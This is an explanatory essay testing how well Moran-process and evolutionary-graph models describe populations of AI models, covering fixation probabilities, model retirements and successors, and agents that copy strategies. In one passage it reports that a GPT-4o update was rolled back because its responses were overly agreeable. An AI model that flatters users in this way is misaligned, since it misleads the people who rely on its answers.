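# Moran-process and evolutionary-graph models of AI model populations: where they break down and what survives

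## The Moran process and what it assumes

The Moran process is a mathematical model of how a new variant spreads or dies out in a population whose size never changes. The statistician Patrick Moran introduced it in 1958, and population geneticists still use it for organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. An extension from 2005, evolutionary graph theory, adds a network whose links determine who can replace whom. Researchers use both mainly to calculate a fixation probability, the chance that a new variant starting from one copy takes over the whole population.

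AI models can be studied the same way. Developers publish a model, other developers train it a little further and publish the result, and users switch from one model to another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses ideas from evolutionary biology to analyze the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. We can also ask, as Moran did, how likely a better model is to take over. The answer is only as good as the fit between the Moran process and the population of AI models, so this section describes the process first.

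### The process step by step

The Moran process models a population of N individuals of two types. The existing type has fitness 1. The new variant has relative fitness r and reproduces r times as often, so r = 1.1 means 10 per cent more often. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, breaks each step into three events.

- One individual reproduces. Each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
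- The offspring is an exact copy of the parent. For a moment the population has N + 1 members.
- One individual dies. Fitness plays no part here, since everyone runs the same risk, and the population returns to size N.

One generation is N of these steps. Many steps change nothing because the parent and the individual that dies are the same type. In Krug's version the parent may die, while in other versions the offspring always replaces another individual. This choice affects how many steps have no effect, but it does not change the fixation probability.

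Suppose the new variant currently has i copies. It gains one if a member of the variant reproduces and a member of the existing type dies, which happens with probability

[ri / (ri + N − i)] × [(N − i) / N].

It loses one in the opposite case, with probability

[(N − i) / (ri + N − i)] × [i / N].

When the probability of a gain is divided by the probability of a loss, everything cancels except r, so a gain is exactly r times as likely as a loss whether the variant has 2 copies or 90. The number of copies therefore takes a random walk between 0 and N with a constant bias, and it stops at either end because a type with no members left cannot reproduce.

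The fixation probability follows from that lean. Write x_i for the chance that a variant with i copies eventually holds all N places, so that x_0 = 0 and x_N = 1. Among the steps that change the count, a share r/(r + 1) add a copy and a share 1/(r + 1) remove one, which gives

x_i = (r · x_{i+1} + x_{i−1}) / (r + 1).

Rearranging, x_{i+1} − x_i = (x_i − x_{i−1}) / r. Each further copy adds 1/r times as much to the chance of takeover as the copy before it did. These N increments have to add up to 1, so x_1 · (1 + 1/r + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1, and summing the series gives the standard formula for a variant that starts from a single copy:

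**ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)**

If the variant is exactly as fit as the existing type (r = 1), all the increments are equal and ρ = 1/N. Krug also explains this without algebra. If every individual starts with its own type and all types are equally fit, types go extinct one after another until one remains. One member of the original population is then the ancestor of everyone. All the original members are equally likely to be that ancestor, so each has a chance of 1/N.

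A few values show how the formula behaves.

| Relative fitness of the new variant | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 (10 per cent worse) | 0.059 | 0.000003 |
| r = 1 (no difference) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| r = 1.1 (10 per cent better) | 0.148 | 0.091 |

In the bottom row, a variant that is 10 per cent better fails to reach fixation about 85 times in 100 in the small population and about 91 times in 100 in the larger one. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2025) note in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* that for r > 1 the fixation probability approaches 1 − 1/r as the population grows, which is 0.091 here, and that fixation is never certain.

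### Drift, and why small populations feel it more

Most of these better variants are lost to drift, which is change in a variant's share caused by chance in which individuals reproduce and die. A single copy with r = 1.1 has a 48 per cent chance (1/2.1) of vanishing at the first event that changes its number of copies. The risk of loss is highest while the variant is rare and falls quickly as it spreads. Starting from n copies, the fixation probability is (1 − 1/r^n) / (1 − 1/r^N), so the same variant with ten copies in a population of 100 already has a 0.61 chance of fixation.

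A variant with a 10 per cent advantage is more likely to take over a population of ten than a population of 100 (0.148 against 0.091, bottom row), but its advantage makes less difference in the smaller population. A variant with no advantage takes over a population of ten one time in ten (middle row), so the 10 per cent advantage raises the chance by only about half. In a population of 100, the same advantage multiplies the chance ninefold. Small populations are also more likely to be taken over by worse variants. A variant that is 10 per cent worse takes over a population of ten about one time in 17, but a population of 100 only about three times in a million (top row).

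A slight advantage matters more in a larger population because chance needs more steps to carry a variant's share from one extreme to the other. With ten places, one death can change the share by a tenth, so a short run of luck can decide the outcome before the advantage has much effect. With 100 places, luck has to hold for much longer. Krug gives the rule of thumb that selection dominates when s is much larger than 1/N, where s = r − 1 is the selection coefficient. At r = 1.1, s is 0.1, which equals 1/N for N = 10 and is ten times 1/N for N = 100.

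Krug also derives that, when selection is strong, a successful takeover lasts about 2 ln(N − 1)/s generations. For r = 1.1 and N = 100, that is about 92 generations, or roughly 9,200 single replacements.

All these numbers assume that deaths are independent of type. Pecho and colleagues changed only that rule. In their model, the offspring of a "replacer" always displaces a member of the other type if one is available. A replacer with no reproductive advantage has a fixation probability of about √(2/(πN)), which is 0.08 for N = 100, compared with 0.01 in the standard process. Their examples include people who focus on persuading those who disagree with them.

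### Individuals on a graph

In the ordinary Moran process, any individual can replace any other. *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, 2005) drops that condition by placing each individual on a point, or vertex, of a network. When the individual at vertex i reproduces, its copy replaces the individual at vertex j with probability w_ij. For each i, these probabilities sum to 1. The ordinary process is the special case in which every vertex has equal links to all the others.

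How much does the network matter? For a large class of networks, it makes no difference to the fixation probability. To state the result, Lieberman and colleagues define the temperature of a vertex as the sum of the weights of the links that lead into it:

T_j = w_1j + w_2j + … + w_Nj.

The occupants of hotter vertices are replaced more often. By the isothermal theorem, a graph has the same fixation probability as the ordinary Moran process, ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N), if and only if all its vertices have the same temperature, T_1 = T_2 = … = T_N. This common temperature must be 1, because each of the N vertices sends out a total weight of 1, so the temperatures sum to N.

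The proof again compares the chances of gaining and losing a vertex. The set of vertices held by the new variant grows when one of its copies replaces a vertex outside the set, and shrinks when a copy of the existing type replaces a vertex inside it. The ratio of gains to losses is therefore r × (weight leaving the set) / (weight entering it). If the weights out of each vertex sum to 1 and the weights into it also sum to 1, the links inside the set cancel, so the weights leaving and entering the set are equal and the ratio is r for any set. The number of vertices the variant holds then follows the same random walk as in the ordinary process, which gives the same fixation probability.

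Rings and square lattices without boundaries satisfy the condition, but they differ in how fast a variant takes over. According to EvoLudo's *Moran graphs*, a variant on a ring forms a single unbroken stretch that can grow only at its two ends, so takeover lasts much longer than in a population where a copy can land anywhere.

Graphs with unequal temperatures change a new variant's chance of taking over as well as the time it takes. In a one-way chain, each individual can replace only its neighbour to the right, so nobody ever replaces the one at the far left. A new variant takes over if it arises at that left end and otherwise dies out. Its chance is 1/N however fit it is, so selection has no effect on the outcome.

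The star does the opposite. It has one central vertex linked to N − 1 outer ones, and the outer vertices have no links to each other. The centre is extremely hot, with temperature N − 1, and each outer vertex is cold, at 1/(N − 1). A variant on one outer vertex can reach another only by way of the centre, and on that route its fitness counts twice. It helps the variant to win the centre, since the outer vertices compete to put their copies there, and it helps again when the occupant of the centre has to reproduce before the next copy from outside overwrites it. For large N the fixation probability becomes

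ρ_star = (1 − 1/r²) / (1 − 1/r^(2N)),

which is the ordinary formula with r² in place of r. At r = 1.1, r² is 1.21 and the chance is 1 − 1/1.21, about 0.17, where the ordinary process gives 0.09. Simulations by Lieberman and colleagues with r = 1.1 converged on the predicted values as the population grew. A graph of this kind is an amplifier of selection: compared with a population in which anyone can replace anyone, it raises the fixation probability of fitter variants and lowers that of less fit ones. Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, put the star's gain at about twofold when r is close to 1, and mention larger constructions that push the chance as near to certainty as one likes, even for a negligible advantage.

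The star's gain depends, though, on the update rule and on where new variants start. It occurs under Birth-death updating, where a copy arises first and then displaces someone. *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2019) reports no gain when the order is reversed. The gain also requires a new variant to start at a random vertex, which on a large star is almost always an outer one. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* reports that the star fails to amplify when newcomers tend to start at the centre. On a star with N = 100, a variant with r = 1.1 that starts at the centre has to reproduce at the very next step, a chance of 1.1/100.1 or about 1 in 91, because any other parent's copy would replace it. Even when the star does amplify, fixation is slow. Hauert (2004),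 in *Evolutionary dynamics*, matched a star and an unstructured population so that a new variant had the same chance of fixation in both, and fixation took much longer on the star.

Few real networks are perfect stars, but many are scale-free, meaning that a few vertices have many links and most have few. Lieberman and colleagues simulated scale-free networks with 100 vertices. These networks amplified selection almost as strongly as a star when the variant was only slightly fitter, but the effect shrank towards zero as the variant's relative fitness r increased.

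### From individuals to AI models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. They are stored in files, so copying the files copies the model. A variant is one distinct AI model, however many copies of it are running. It may be a new release, a fine-tune (an existing model trained further on new data) or a merge (a combination of several models' weights). A running copy is one instance of a variant, loaded on hardware and answering requests. The provider is the firm that trains or serves a variant and decides its price, its availability and when to withdraw it.

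Two kinds of intermediary connect users to model variants. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores models and lets users download their weights. A router sends each user request to one of many models and does not distribute weights.

Researchers already describe AI models in terms of descent. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) calls the original model the "ancestor" and the fine-tuned one the "descendant". *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines a model tree, in which the root was not fine-tuned from another model, every other model has exactly one parent, and models with the same parent are siblings. Real collections don't always fit this definition, because a merge of two models has two parents. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) includes merged models among the descendants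 it studies.

It takes little to get from this vocabulary to a full Moran model. The naive mapping looks like this.

| Moran process on a graph | AI models |
|---|---|
| Individual | Variant |
| Reproduction | Someone downloads the variant, or a user adopts it |
| Death | The user drops the variant used before |
| Population size N | The number of places for models to fill |
| Relative fitness r | How much better the variant is than its rivals |
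| Central vertex of a star | Hub or router |

Under this mapping, if 100 applications all run on the same model and one switches to a newcomer that is 10 per cent better, the newcomer eventually takes over all 100 with probability 0.09 in the ordinary Moran process. If the applications are instead arranged as a star around a central hub, the probability rises to 0.17. One could argue from these results that hubs make the market better at finding good models, or that most good models will disappear through bad luck.

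The model is attractive partly because the calculation needs only two numbers and the structure of a network. It also provides a baseline that discussions of AI competition usually lack. If variants of equal quality displace one another by drift, then a model's dominance is weak evidence that it was better, and the theory gives the probability of such a displacement.

The Moran process has also been applied outside biology. The textbook chapter *Moran Process* opens with a reading group in which everyone cites the same textbook until one student starts citing a recent preprint. Students in this example switch sources instead of dying and being replaced. Lieberman and colleagues proposed human organisations as another application. They suggested that only the chief executive's ideas can prevail in a company shaped like a one-way chain, while a star or a scale-free network would help a good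 idea spread from anyone who has it. Substituting AI models for ideas gives nearly all of the naive mapping.

Laufer and colleagues are more cautious. They compared related models using the descriptions that developers publish, and found that models in the same family resemble each other. But siblings tend to resemble each other more than parents resemble their children, contrary to what standard models of asexual reproduction would predict. The family trees do reflect inheritance, but they record only where each model came from, and the Moran process requires much more than ancestry.

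### The assumptions to test

1. **There is a well-defined individual.** Every quantity above is a count or is built on one: N individuals, i of which belong to the new variant. The naive mapping is already unsteady here. Its table makes each variant an individual, but in the example of the 100 applications the things that number 100 are places, and a variant is what occupies them. A count of variants, of running copies or of users would each give a different N and a different starting point.

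2. **N is fixed.** Each new copy costs some other individual its place. This is what turns reproduction into competition, and it supplies the upper end of the random walk. If copies can accumulate without displacing anything, a variant can grow without limit and still never make up the whole population.

3. **Replacements happen one at a time, along fixed links.** The count moves by at most one per step, and the weights w_ij stay the same throughout. Lieberman and colleagues left open how a graph might itself change as a result of the evolution that takes place on it. Deaths must also be blind to type. The replacers of Pecho and colleagues break that rule, and a firm that courts only its rival's customers would break it in much the same way.

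4. **Variation is rare and undirected, and a new variant starts from one copy.** The formula follows a single newcomer to its end before the next one arrives. Krug's results put a figure on "rare". Better variants take over one at a time only if the gap between successful ones, 1/(N·s·U), is longer than a takeover, where U is the rate of advantageous changes per individual and generation. The advantage s cancels from the comparison, and for N = 100 the condition allows no more than about one advantageous change in 900 reproductions. "Undirected" means that changes arise without regard to whether they will help. Where designers aim at a goal, a different tool, the Price equation, keeps selection apart from change between parent and offspring. The single copy matters because a launch with ten copies out of 100 has, as above, a chance of 0.61 instead of 0.09.

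5. **Fitness is a property of the variant and shows itself in reproduction.** One number, r, has to describe the variant when it is rare and when it is common, and in the hands of every user. Lieberman and colleagues also examined the case in which fitness depends on the neighbours. On a one-way ring, whether selection favoured the newcomer then turned on which neighbour each individual interacted with. It matters as well where in the cycle fitness acts. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015), in *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*, show that under death-Birth updating the isothermal theorem holds only for variants that differ in how readily they die, and fails for those that differ in how often they reproduce.

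## What counts as an individual when one model serves many users

To calculate a fixation probability, we first have to decide what counts as an individual. In a colony of bacteria, it is the cell, which belongs to one type, copies itself and leaves a gap when it dies. With an AI model, no single thing has all these roles. The weights determine the type, running copies respond to users, users choose between variants, and the provider decides which variants to offer. Any of the four could be the individual in a Moran process, and each gives a different population size N.

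### The retirement of GPT-5.5

One event shows how much the four differ. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, from ChatGPT's separate Work mode and from Codex, its coding tool. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes OpenAI's announcements, records that the change did not affect the API (application programming interface), through which other firms' programs send requests to a model. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra among the newer models that OpenAI recommended to Codex users.

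Subscribers lost GPT-5.5, while developers kept access through the API. A single programmer could see both outcomes, since Codex accepts either a ChatGPT subscription or an API key and only subscription access ended. OpenAI had split GPT-5.4 in the same way six weeks earlier. OpenAI (2026) announced that from 31 August, people who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT would lose that model, while the API and Codex sessions with an API key would keep it. On 1 December, GPT-5.5 still had no API shutdown date, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

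Whether GPT-5.5 has died out depends on the individual we choose.

| Individual | N | A copy | A death | GPT-5.5 after 14 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | Distinct variants in existence | A new variant trained from an old one | Loss of every stored file | Alive |
| Running copy | Copies loaded on hardware | Loading the weights on another machine | Unloading them | Alive, probably in smaller numbers |
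| User or application | Users or applications that choose a model | One more user takes up the variant | A user gives it up | Extinct in ChatGPT, alive among API customers |
| Product name | Names on a provider's menu | No real equivalent | Removal from the menu | Gone from one menu, present on another |

### Weights and running copies

The naive mapping counted each distinct set of weights as an individual. Copying a model therefore adds nothing to the population size N, which rises only when someone trains a changed version. Because each changed version is a new type, every type has exactly one member for as long as it exists. A variant could reach fixation only if people deleted all the others, so there is no random walk between 0 and N.

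Deaths among weights are also rare, and one can cause others. OpenAI must still hold the weights of GPT-5.5 to answer API requests, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. In the Moran process, a parent's death has no effect on its offspring, but retiring a model at OpenAI can also retire the fine-tuned versions made from it. OpenAI scheduled the older models GPT-5 and o3 to leave the API on 11 December 2026, and TecAdmin reports that customers' fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule. The files may well stay in storage, but after that date customers can no longer use them.

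Running copies look more like organisms because they are numerous, each belongs to one variant, and loading the weights on another machine produces an exact duplicate. ChatGPT stopped sending requests to GPT-5.5 after 14 October, so the number of running copies presumably fell, though only OpenAI knows by how much.

Running copies don't undergo drift, because chance changes in their numbers don't carry over from one moment to the next. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 copies, half of variant A and half of variant B, and customers like both equally. If the copies followed a Moran process, A's share would typically move by about 0.7 percentage points in the first generation. The next generation would start from the new share, so the typical deviation would grow to about 7 points after 100 generations, and eventually only one variant would be left.

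In a data centre, the provider loads as many copies of each model variant as it needs to serve the requests, so copy numbers don't drift as they would in a Moran process. If a power fault takes out 50 copies of A, the provider reloads A from the stored file, and the loss has no lasting effect. The requests themselves still vary by chance. With a million requests an hour, each equally likely to be for A or B, A's share of an hour's requests varies by about 0.05 percentage points. But these deviations don't accumulate, because next hour's requests don't depend on how many copies of A were running this hour.

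Demand determines the number of running copies, so a Moran process that counts copies would leave out what drives the changes in its counts. Providers can also add copies of one variant without removing copies of another, which breaks the assumption of a fixed population size.

### Users and applications

Users are the next candidate because demand comes from them. On this view, the individual is a user or application that has chosen a model. Users don't reproduce when a variant spreads or die when it disappears. They are places that variants compete to occupy, like the 100 applications in the earlier example.

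Counting each user as an individual, with the model they use as its type, fits better than the other candidates for two reasons. When a user switches models, one variant's gain is another's loss. Chance also has lasting effects, because people who hear about a model from a colleague or happen to try it on a day it works well tend to stay once they switch, and may recommend it to others.

The person who uses a model isn't always the one who chooses it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that in Business and Enterprise workspaces, administrators may control which models members can use. A company with 5,000 employees might therefore count as one individual, since its administrator could switch them all to another model with a single decision. Some users also have more than one model. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT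 automatically switches them to GPT-5.6.

Users also come and go, which makes it hard to say what the fixed population is. Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton (2026), in *Discrete Event Population Updates*, faced the same problem with simulated customers who join a queue and later leave it. They assumed that customers arrive at random from a large outside pool in which each member holds a strategy. The pool's composition persists after customers leave, and evolution occurs in the pool. For AI models, the equivalent would be a fixed set of jobs that need a model, regardless of who is doing them.

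In a population of a million users, drift is unlikely to change a model's share much if that share is large. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) model platforms such as Airbnb and Uber with a finite population of service providers and infinitely many users, since users typically far outnumber providers. If the same holds for AI models, drift matters mainly in small groups, such as a team of 20 whose members copy each other's habits.

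### When the model behind a name changes

Treating the user as the individual works as long as users are the ones who change models. Often the provider changes the model for them and keeps the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) document one case. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, then a standard model in ChatGPT. Four days later it reported that it had reverted the latest update because the responses were overly agreeable.

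Anyone who had selected GPT-4o moved to a new version and back without changing a setting. Counting users by model name would show no change over those four days, while counting them by the version that answered them would show one variant spreading to all GPT-4o users and then disappearing. A random walk would not produce that pattern, because the new version's share didn't depend on how many users had tried or liked it.

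Some model labels are meant to refer to different models over time. ChatGPT's model menu used to include an entry called Latest. According to OpenAI, when it introduced GPT-6 there, existing Latest selections moved to GPT-6, while users who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. Two people using the same model the day before could end up on different ones, depending on which label they had selected. The Latest users moved as a block, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol still made their own choice.

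Developers can protect themselves to some extent with snapshots, which OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes as a way to lock an application to one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. But a locked version lasts only as long as the provider serves it, and what happens after that depends on the provider. TecAdmin reports that when OpenAI shuts a model down in the API, requests that name it return an error. The application then stops working, and the model's place stays empty until someone picks a replacement.

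TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reported in November that Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash automatically from 1 December. Applications would keep running, but their answers, speed and cost would change. Google would choose the replacement itself, and the old name would keep working after the model was retired, so continued requests under that name would not be evidence of user loyalty.

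This also rules out the product name as the individual. Names don't reproduce, since a provider creates each one, and a name can refer to different models on different days or to several things at once. For example, on 30 October, two weeks after GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT, Releasebot recorded that approved customers could still use GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research, a version for the life sciences. If we count the name "ChatGPT" as the individual, there were no deaths in October.

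Like a model name, an old conversation can stay the same while the model behind it changes. After OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, it warned that older chats now ran on GPT-5.5 equivalents and that outputs might differ when users continued them.

A workable count has to record which variant answers each user, regardless of its label, and whether the user or the provider made the last change. A Moran process may describe changes made by users, but it replaces one individual at a time, so it fails when a provider's change moves many users together.

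### Six hundred users at once

If 600 of 1,000 users have an old model and 400 have a new one with 10 per cent higher fitness (r = 1.1), the new model needs at least 600 Moran steps to replace the old one, because each step changes its count by at most one. If selection proceeds at its average pace, the takeover lasts roughly 80 generations, or 80,000 steps. A provider can make the same change in one event by withdrawing the old model and moving its users to the new one.

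Population geneticists have a model for jumps of this size. Some marine animals, such as oysters, release enormous numbers of eggs, and in a lucky season one parent's offspring can make up a large part of the next generation. Eldon and Wakeley (2006) modified the Moran process to include this. In most steps one parent still has one offspring, but occasionally a single parent's offspring replace a fraction ψ of the population.

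Suppose two variants are equally fit and the new one has share x. The parent in a large event belongs to the new variant with probability x. Its share after the event is

x(1 − ψ) + ψ with probability x, and

x(1 − ψ) with probability 1 − x.

The expected frequency after a large event is still x, so these events favour neither variant, and a neutral newcomer that starts from one copy still has a fixation probability of 1/N. However, they cause much larger random changes in frequency. The variance of the change is ψ²x(1 − x), compared with 2x(1 − x)/N² for one ordinary Moran step. With ψ = 0.6 and N = 1,000, one large event adds as much random variation as 180,000 ordinary steps, or 180 generations of drift.

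Der, Epstein and Plotkin (2012) added selection to this model and found that, despite the extra randomness, selection has a much stronger effect than in a standard population with the same amount of drift. A fitter variant can even be certain to reach fixation.

The reason becomes clear if we follow a fitter variant while it is still rare in a very large population. The parent in a large event then almost always belongs to the other type, so the event multiplies the variant's share by 1 − ψ. Between events the share grows by a factor of about e^s per generation, where s = r − 1. If large events occur λ times per generation on average, the logarithm of the share rises by s per generation through selection and falls by λ · ln(1/(1 − ψ)) through large events. The variant recovers faster than it loses ground if

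**s > λ · ln(1/(1 − ψ)).**

With ψ = 0.6 and one large event every 20 generations (λ = 0.05), the right-hand side is 0.046. A variant with r = 1.1 has s = 0.1, more than twice that. Its share grows about 7.4-fold in the 20 generations between two events, and the next event cuts it to 40 per cent of that, so the variant ends up about three times as common as before.

Ordinary drift can eliminate a rare variant. A large event removes the same proportion of a variant's copies whether the variant is rare or common, so in a very large population it never removes the last copy. Once the fitter variant is common, large events disadvantage the old type, which is now rare.

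An ordinary Moran population with the same variance per generation as these large events would have about 111 members. In that population, a variant with r = 1.1 and a 5 per cent share takes over with a probability of about 0.4. With large events in a very large population, the same variant is certain to take over. This doesn't hold for a variant with only one copy, because an ordinary step can still remove it.

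### The provider chooses the successor

The result of Der, Epstein and Plotkin depends on how the parent and the individuals to be replaced are chosen. Both are determined differently when an AI model is retired, so the result doesn't show that frequent retirements make the market better at picking good models.

In the Eldon–Wakeley model, the parent is chosen at random from the whole population. If 100 of 1,000 users have GPT-5.6 Sol and all models are equally fit, that model has a one-in-ten chance of supplying the parent in a large reproduction event. OpenAI, by contrast, named its recommended replacements in advance. Random selection among existing users also cannot pick a model that has no users, but a provider can make a new model the default at launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 for eligible ChatGPT subscribers.

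The replaced individuals differ too. In the Eldon–Wakeley model they are a random sample, so a large event takes users from every variant in proportion to its share. A retirement takes all the users of one variant and none from the others. If x_old and x_new are the shares of the old model and its successor, and a fraction p of the old model's users end up on the successor, then after the retirement

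x_new′ = x_new + p · x_old, and x_old′ = 0.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 users have the old model, 100 have the successor, and a fraction p = 0.8 of the old model's users move to the successor when the developer retires the old model. The successor ends with 100 + 0.8 × 600 = 580 users. Relative fitness does not enter the calculation. It may affect p, since users who dislike the successor can go elsewhere, but the old model ends with no users even if most of them thought it was the best available.

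TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a recommended replacement for GPT-5.5, will itself leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, ten weeks after its predecessor. OpenAI's general rule is to retire models two generations back to free computing capacity for newer ones. Some users protested that the newer models were worse, and one called GPT-5.6 Sol the only model usable for cybersecurity research. These are selected comments from social media, so they don't tell us how most users felt. But the rule is based on a model's age, so a model's lifetime depends mainly on how quickly OpenAI releases the next two generations.

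The useful quantities for a retirement are its date, the named successor and p, the probability that a user follows the default. A provider publishes the first two in advance and can measure p from its own records. The only remaining randomness is in how individual users respond, and it is small. If 600 users each follow the default with probability 0.8, the number who do so typically varies by about 10 around an average of 480.

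### Agents that copy one another

A population of AI agents, programs that use a model to pursue a goal by taking actions, can avoid all of these difficulties because the experimenter can set the rules in advance. Suppose each of 50 agents follows one strategy at a time, such as a written plan for bargaining, and at each step one agent replaces its strategy with a copy of another's. N then stays at 50, a copy is an agent adopting a strategy, and a death is that agent losing its previous one. What each strategy's name refers to is fixed, and the number of agents following a strategy changes by at most one per step.

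Knight and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with simple customers instead of AI agents. The customers choose between several queues, like students looking for a free seat on different floors of a library. A strategy sets the order in which a customer tries the queues and the longest they will wait at each. In one example, two strategies each allow 12 units of waiting in total. Under one, a customer waits up to 3 units at the first queue and then up to 9 at the second. Under the other, a customer starts at the second queue and waits up to 6 units at each.

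How well a strategy works depends on how many others use it, so a fixed r won't do. The simulation instead estimates each strategy's fitness from experience, as

f = e^(−κC),

where C is the average cost to customers who use the strategy, mostly time spent waiting, and κ sets how strongly cost affects copying. Whenever a customer leaves, the program updates the estimate for that customer's strategy. Moran steps then change the mix of strategies while the queues keep running. The usual method runs a separate batch of short simulations for each state of the population. The new method reached comparable precision tens of times faster.

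What counts as an individual is clear here, but the agents must also change strategy in the way the Moran process prescribes, and its rule is odd for anything that can make decisions. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, point out that the Moran process has no step at which a player decides whether to accept a new strategy, so the player must take whatever strategy is drawn for it. Biological models didn't need this step because an organism can't choose its parents.

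They formalise this by defining a purely extrinsic dynamic, a rule for changing strategies that depends only on how well others are doing. The definition has three conditions.

- The chance of a change depends only on what the players earn in the current state, and never on what anyone would earn after the change.
- The chance rises with the earnings of players who already use the new strategy, and doesn't rise with the earnings of anyone else.
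- The rule has no built-in preference for a particular strategy.

The proof that the Moran process satisfies them is short. Leave aside random mutation, and let A be the total fitness of the players who use the new strategy and B the total fitness of everyone else. A given player switches to the new strategy in one step with probability

A / [N(A + B)].

This depends only on current fitness and treats all strategies alike, so it meets the first and third conditions. It also meets the second, because the fraction grows when a user of the new strategy earns more, which increases A, and shrinks when anyone else earns more, which increases B.

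The formula ignores whether a strategy suits the agent that copies it. Suppose four agents have fitness 6, 2, 2 and 2. The first uses strategy X, which works well because that agent has a large computing budget, and the others use Y. At each step, a given Y user switches to X with probability 6/(4 × 12), or one in eight. The probability is the same even for a Y user with a small budget, whose fitness would fall from 2 to 1 under X.

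In intrinsic dynamics, a player considers its own earnings instead of comparing them with other players' earnings. In introspection dynamics, it compares what it earns now with what it would earn from the alternative. The agent with the small budget would compare the 2 it earns from Y with the 1 it would earn by switching, and would probably keep Y. In aspiration dynamics, a player compares its earnings with a target level and tends to change strategy when it falls short.

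The choice between the two kinds of rule can change the result. Foster and colleagues studied a public goods game in which players decide whether to pay into a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally, and their contributions differ in size. A player who pays nothing still gets a share, so free riders tend to earn more than contributors, and others copy them. They prove that purely extrinsic dynamics set an upper limit on how often players cooperate, and show that introspection and aspiration dynamics can exceed it. An experimenter who makes AI agents copy one another by Moran's rule therefore limits how much cooperation can emerge.

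The distinction also applies to people choosing AI models. Someone who adopts whichever model is most successful with others follows an extrinsic rule, and a Moran process could describe the choice. The user who kept GPT-5.6 Sol for cybersecurity research had compared models on their own work, which is closer to introspection, so a model's popularity with other users would help little in predicting what that user does next.

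## Population size when copying costs almost nothing

With a fixed population size, one variant can grow only if another shrinks, so even two equally good models can't coexist forever in a Moran population.

The market for AI models need not have a fixed size, as the population in a Moran process does. Someone who starts using AI for the first time takes no user away from an existing model, and a programmer who adopts a second model can keep the first. Anyone who has the weights can also copy them at almost no cost. One variant can therefore grow without the others shrinking.

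### Survival without a fixed population

A branching process describes this growth without a population size N. An adoption is the use of one variant by one user or application, so someone who uses two models counts as two adoptions. Each adoption leads to another at rate b, for instance when a user recommends the model to a colleague, and ends at rate d, when the user drops the model. Adoptions begin and end independently of one another, and rival variants don't appear in the calculation.

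Let q be the probability that a variant with one adoption eventually dies out. With probability d/(b + d) the first event is that the user drops the model, and the variant is gone. Otherwise there are now two adoptions, and the variant dies out only if both lines do, which has probability q². So

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] · q².

This rearranges to (1 − q)(d − bq) = 0, which has the solutions q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is no larger than d, extinction is certain. When b is larger, the answer is d/b. To see why, consider the chance that the variant dies out within a given number of rounds of events. It starts at 0, and each further round puts the previous value into the right-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side rises with q and equals d/b when q = d/b, so the chance climbs towards d/b and never passes it. The probability of survival from one adoption is therefore

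**1 − d/b.**

If time is measured in average adoption lengths, d = 1. With b = 1.2, the variant survives with probability 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17. In a Moran population of 1,000, a newcomer that is only as good as the others takes over with probability 1/1,000, or 0.001.

For a large population, the Moran formula also gives 0.17 when r = 1.2, but relative fitness r compares a variant with its rivals, while b/d compares its gains with its losses. Suppose 100 variants each start with one adoption, and all have b = 1.2 and d = 1. About 17 survive and keep growing. If the same 100 variants each held one place in a Moran population, drift would eventually eliminate all but one.

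The figure of 0.17 also depends on how unevenly users pass a model on. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane used a branching process to show that a beneficial mutation with advantage s survives with probability of about 2s in a large population of constant size. He assumed that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, according to UBC's *RATES OF EVOLUTION*. The probability is only about s in the process above because the number of new adoptions varies more. Some adoptions end at once, and others last long enough to lead to many more. With a mean of 1.2, Haldane's assumption gives 0.31 instead of 0.17. Recommendations of AI models probably vary more than in either calculation, since one popular coding tool can bring in thousands of users while most individuals bring in none. A variant with a single user may therefore have less than a 0.17 chance of surviving.

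### Launching with many users

If a variant starts with n adoptions, it dies out only if all n lines do, so it survives with probability 1 − (d/b)^n. Starting with ten adoptions instead of one raises that probability from 0.17 to 0.84.

| Adoptions at launch | Survival with b = 1.01, d = 1 | Survival with b = 1.2, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.63 | Practically 1 |
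| 1,000 | 0.99995 | Practically 1 |

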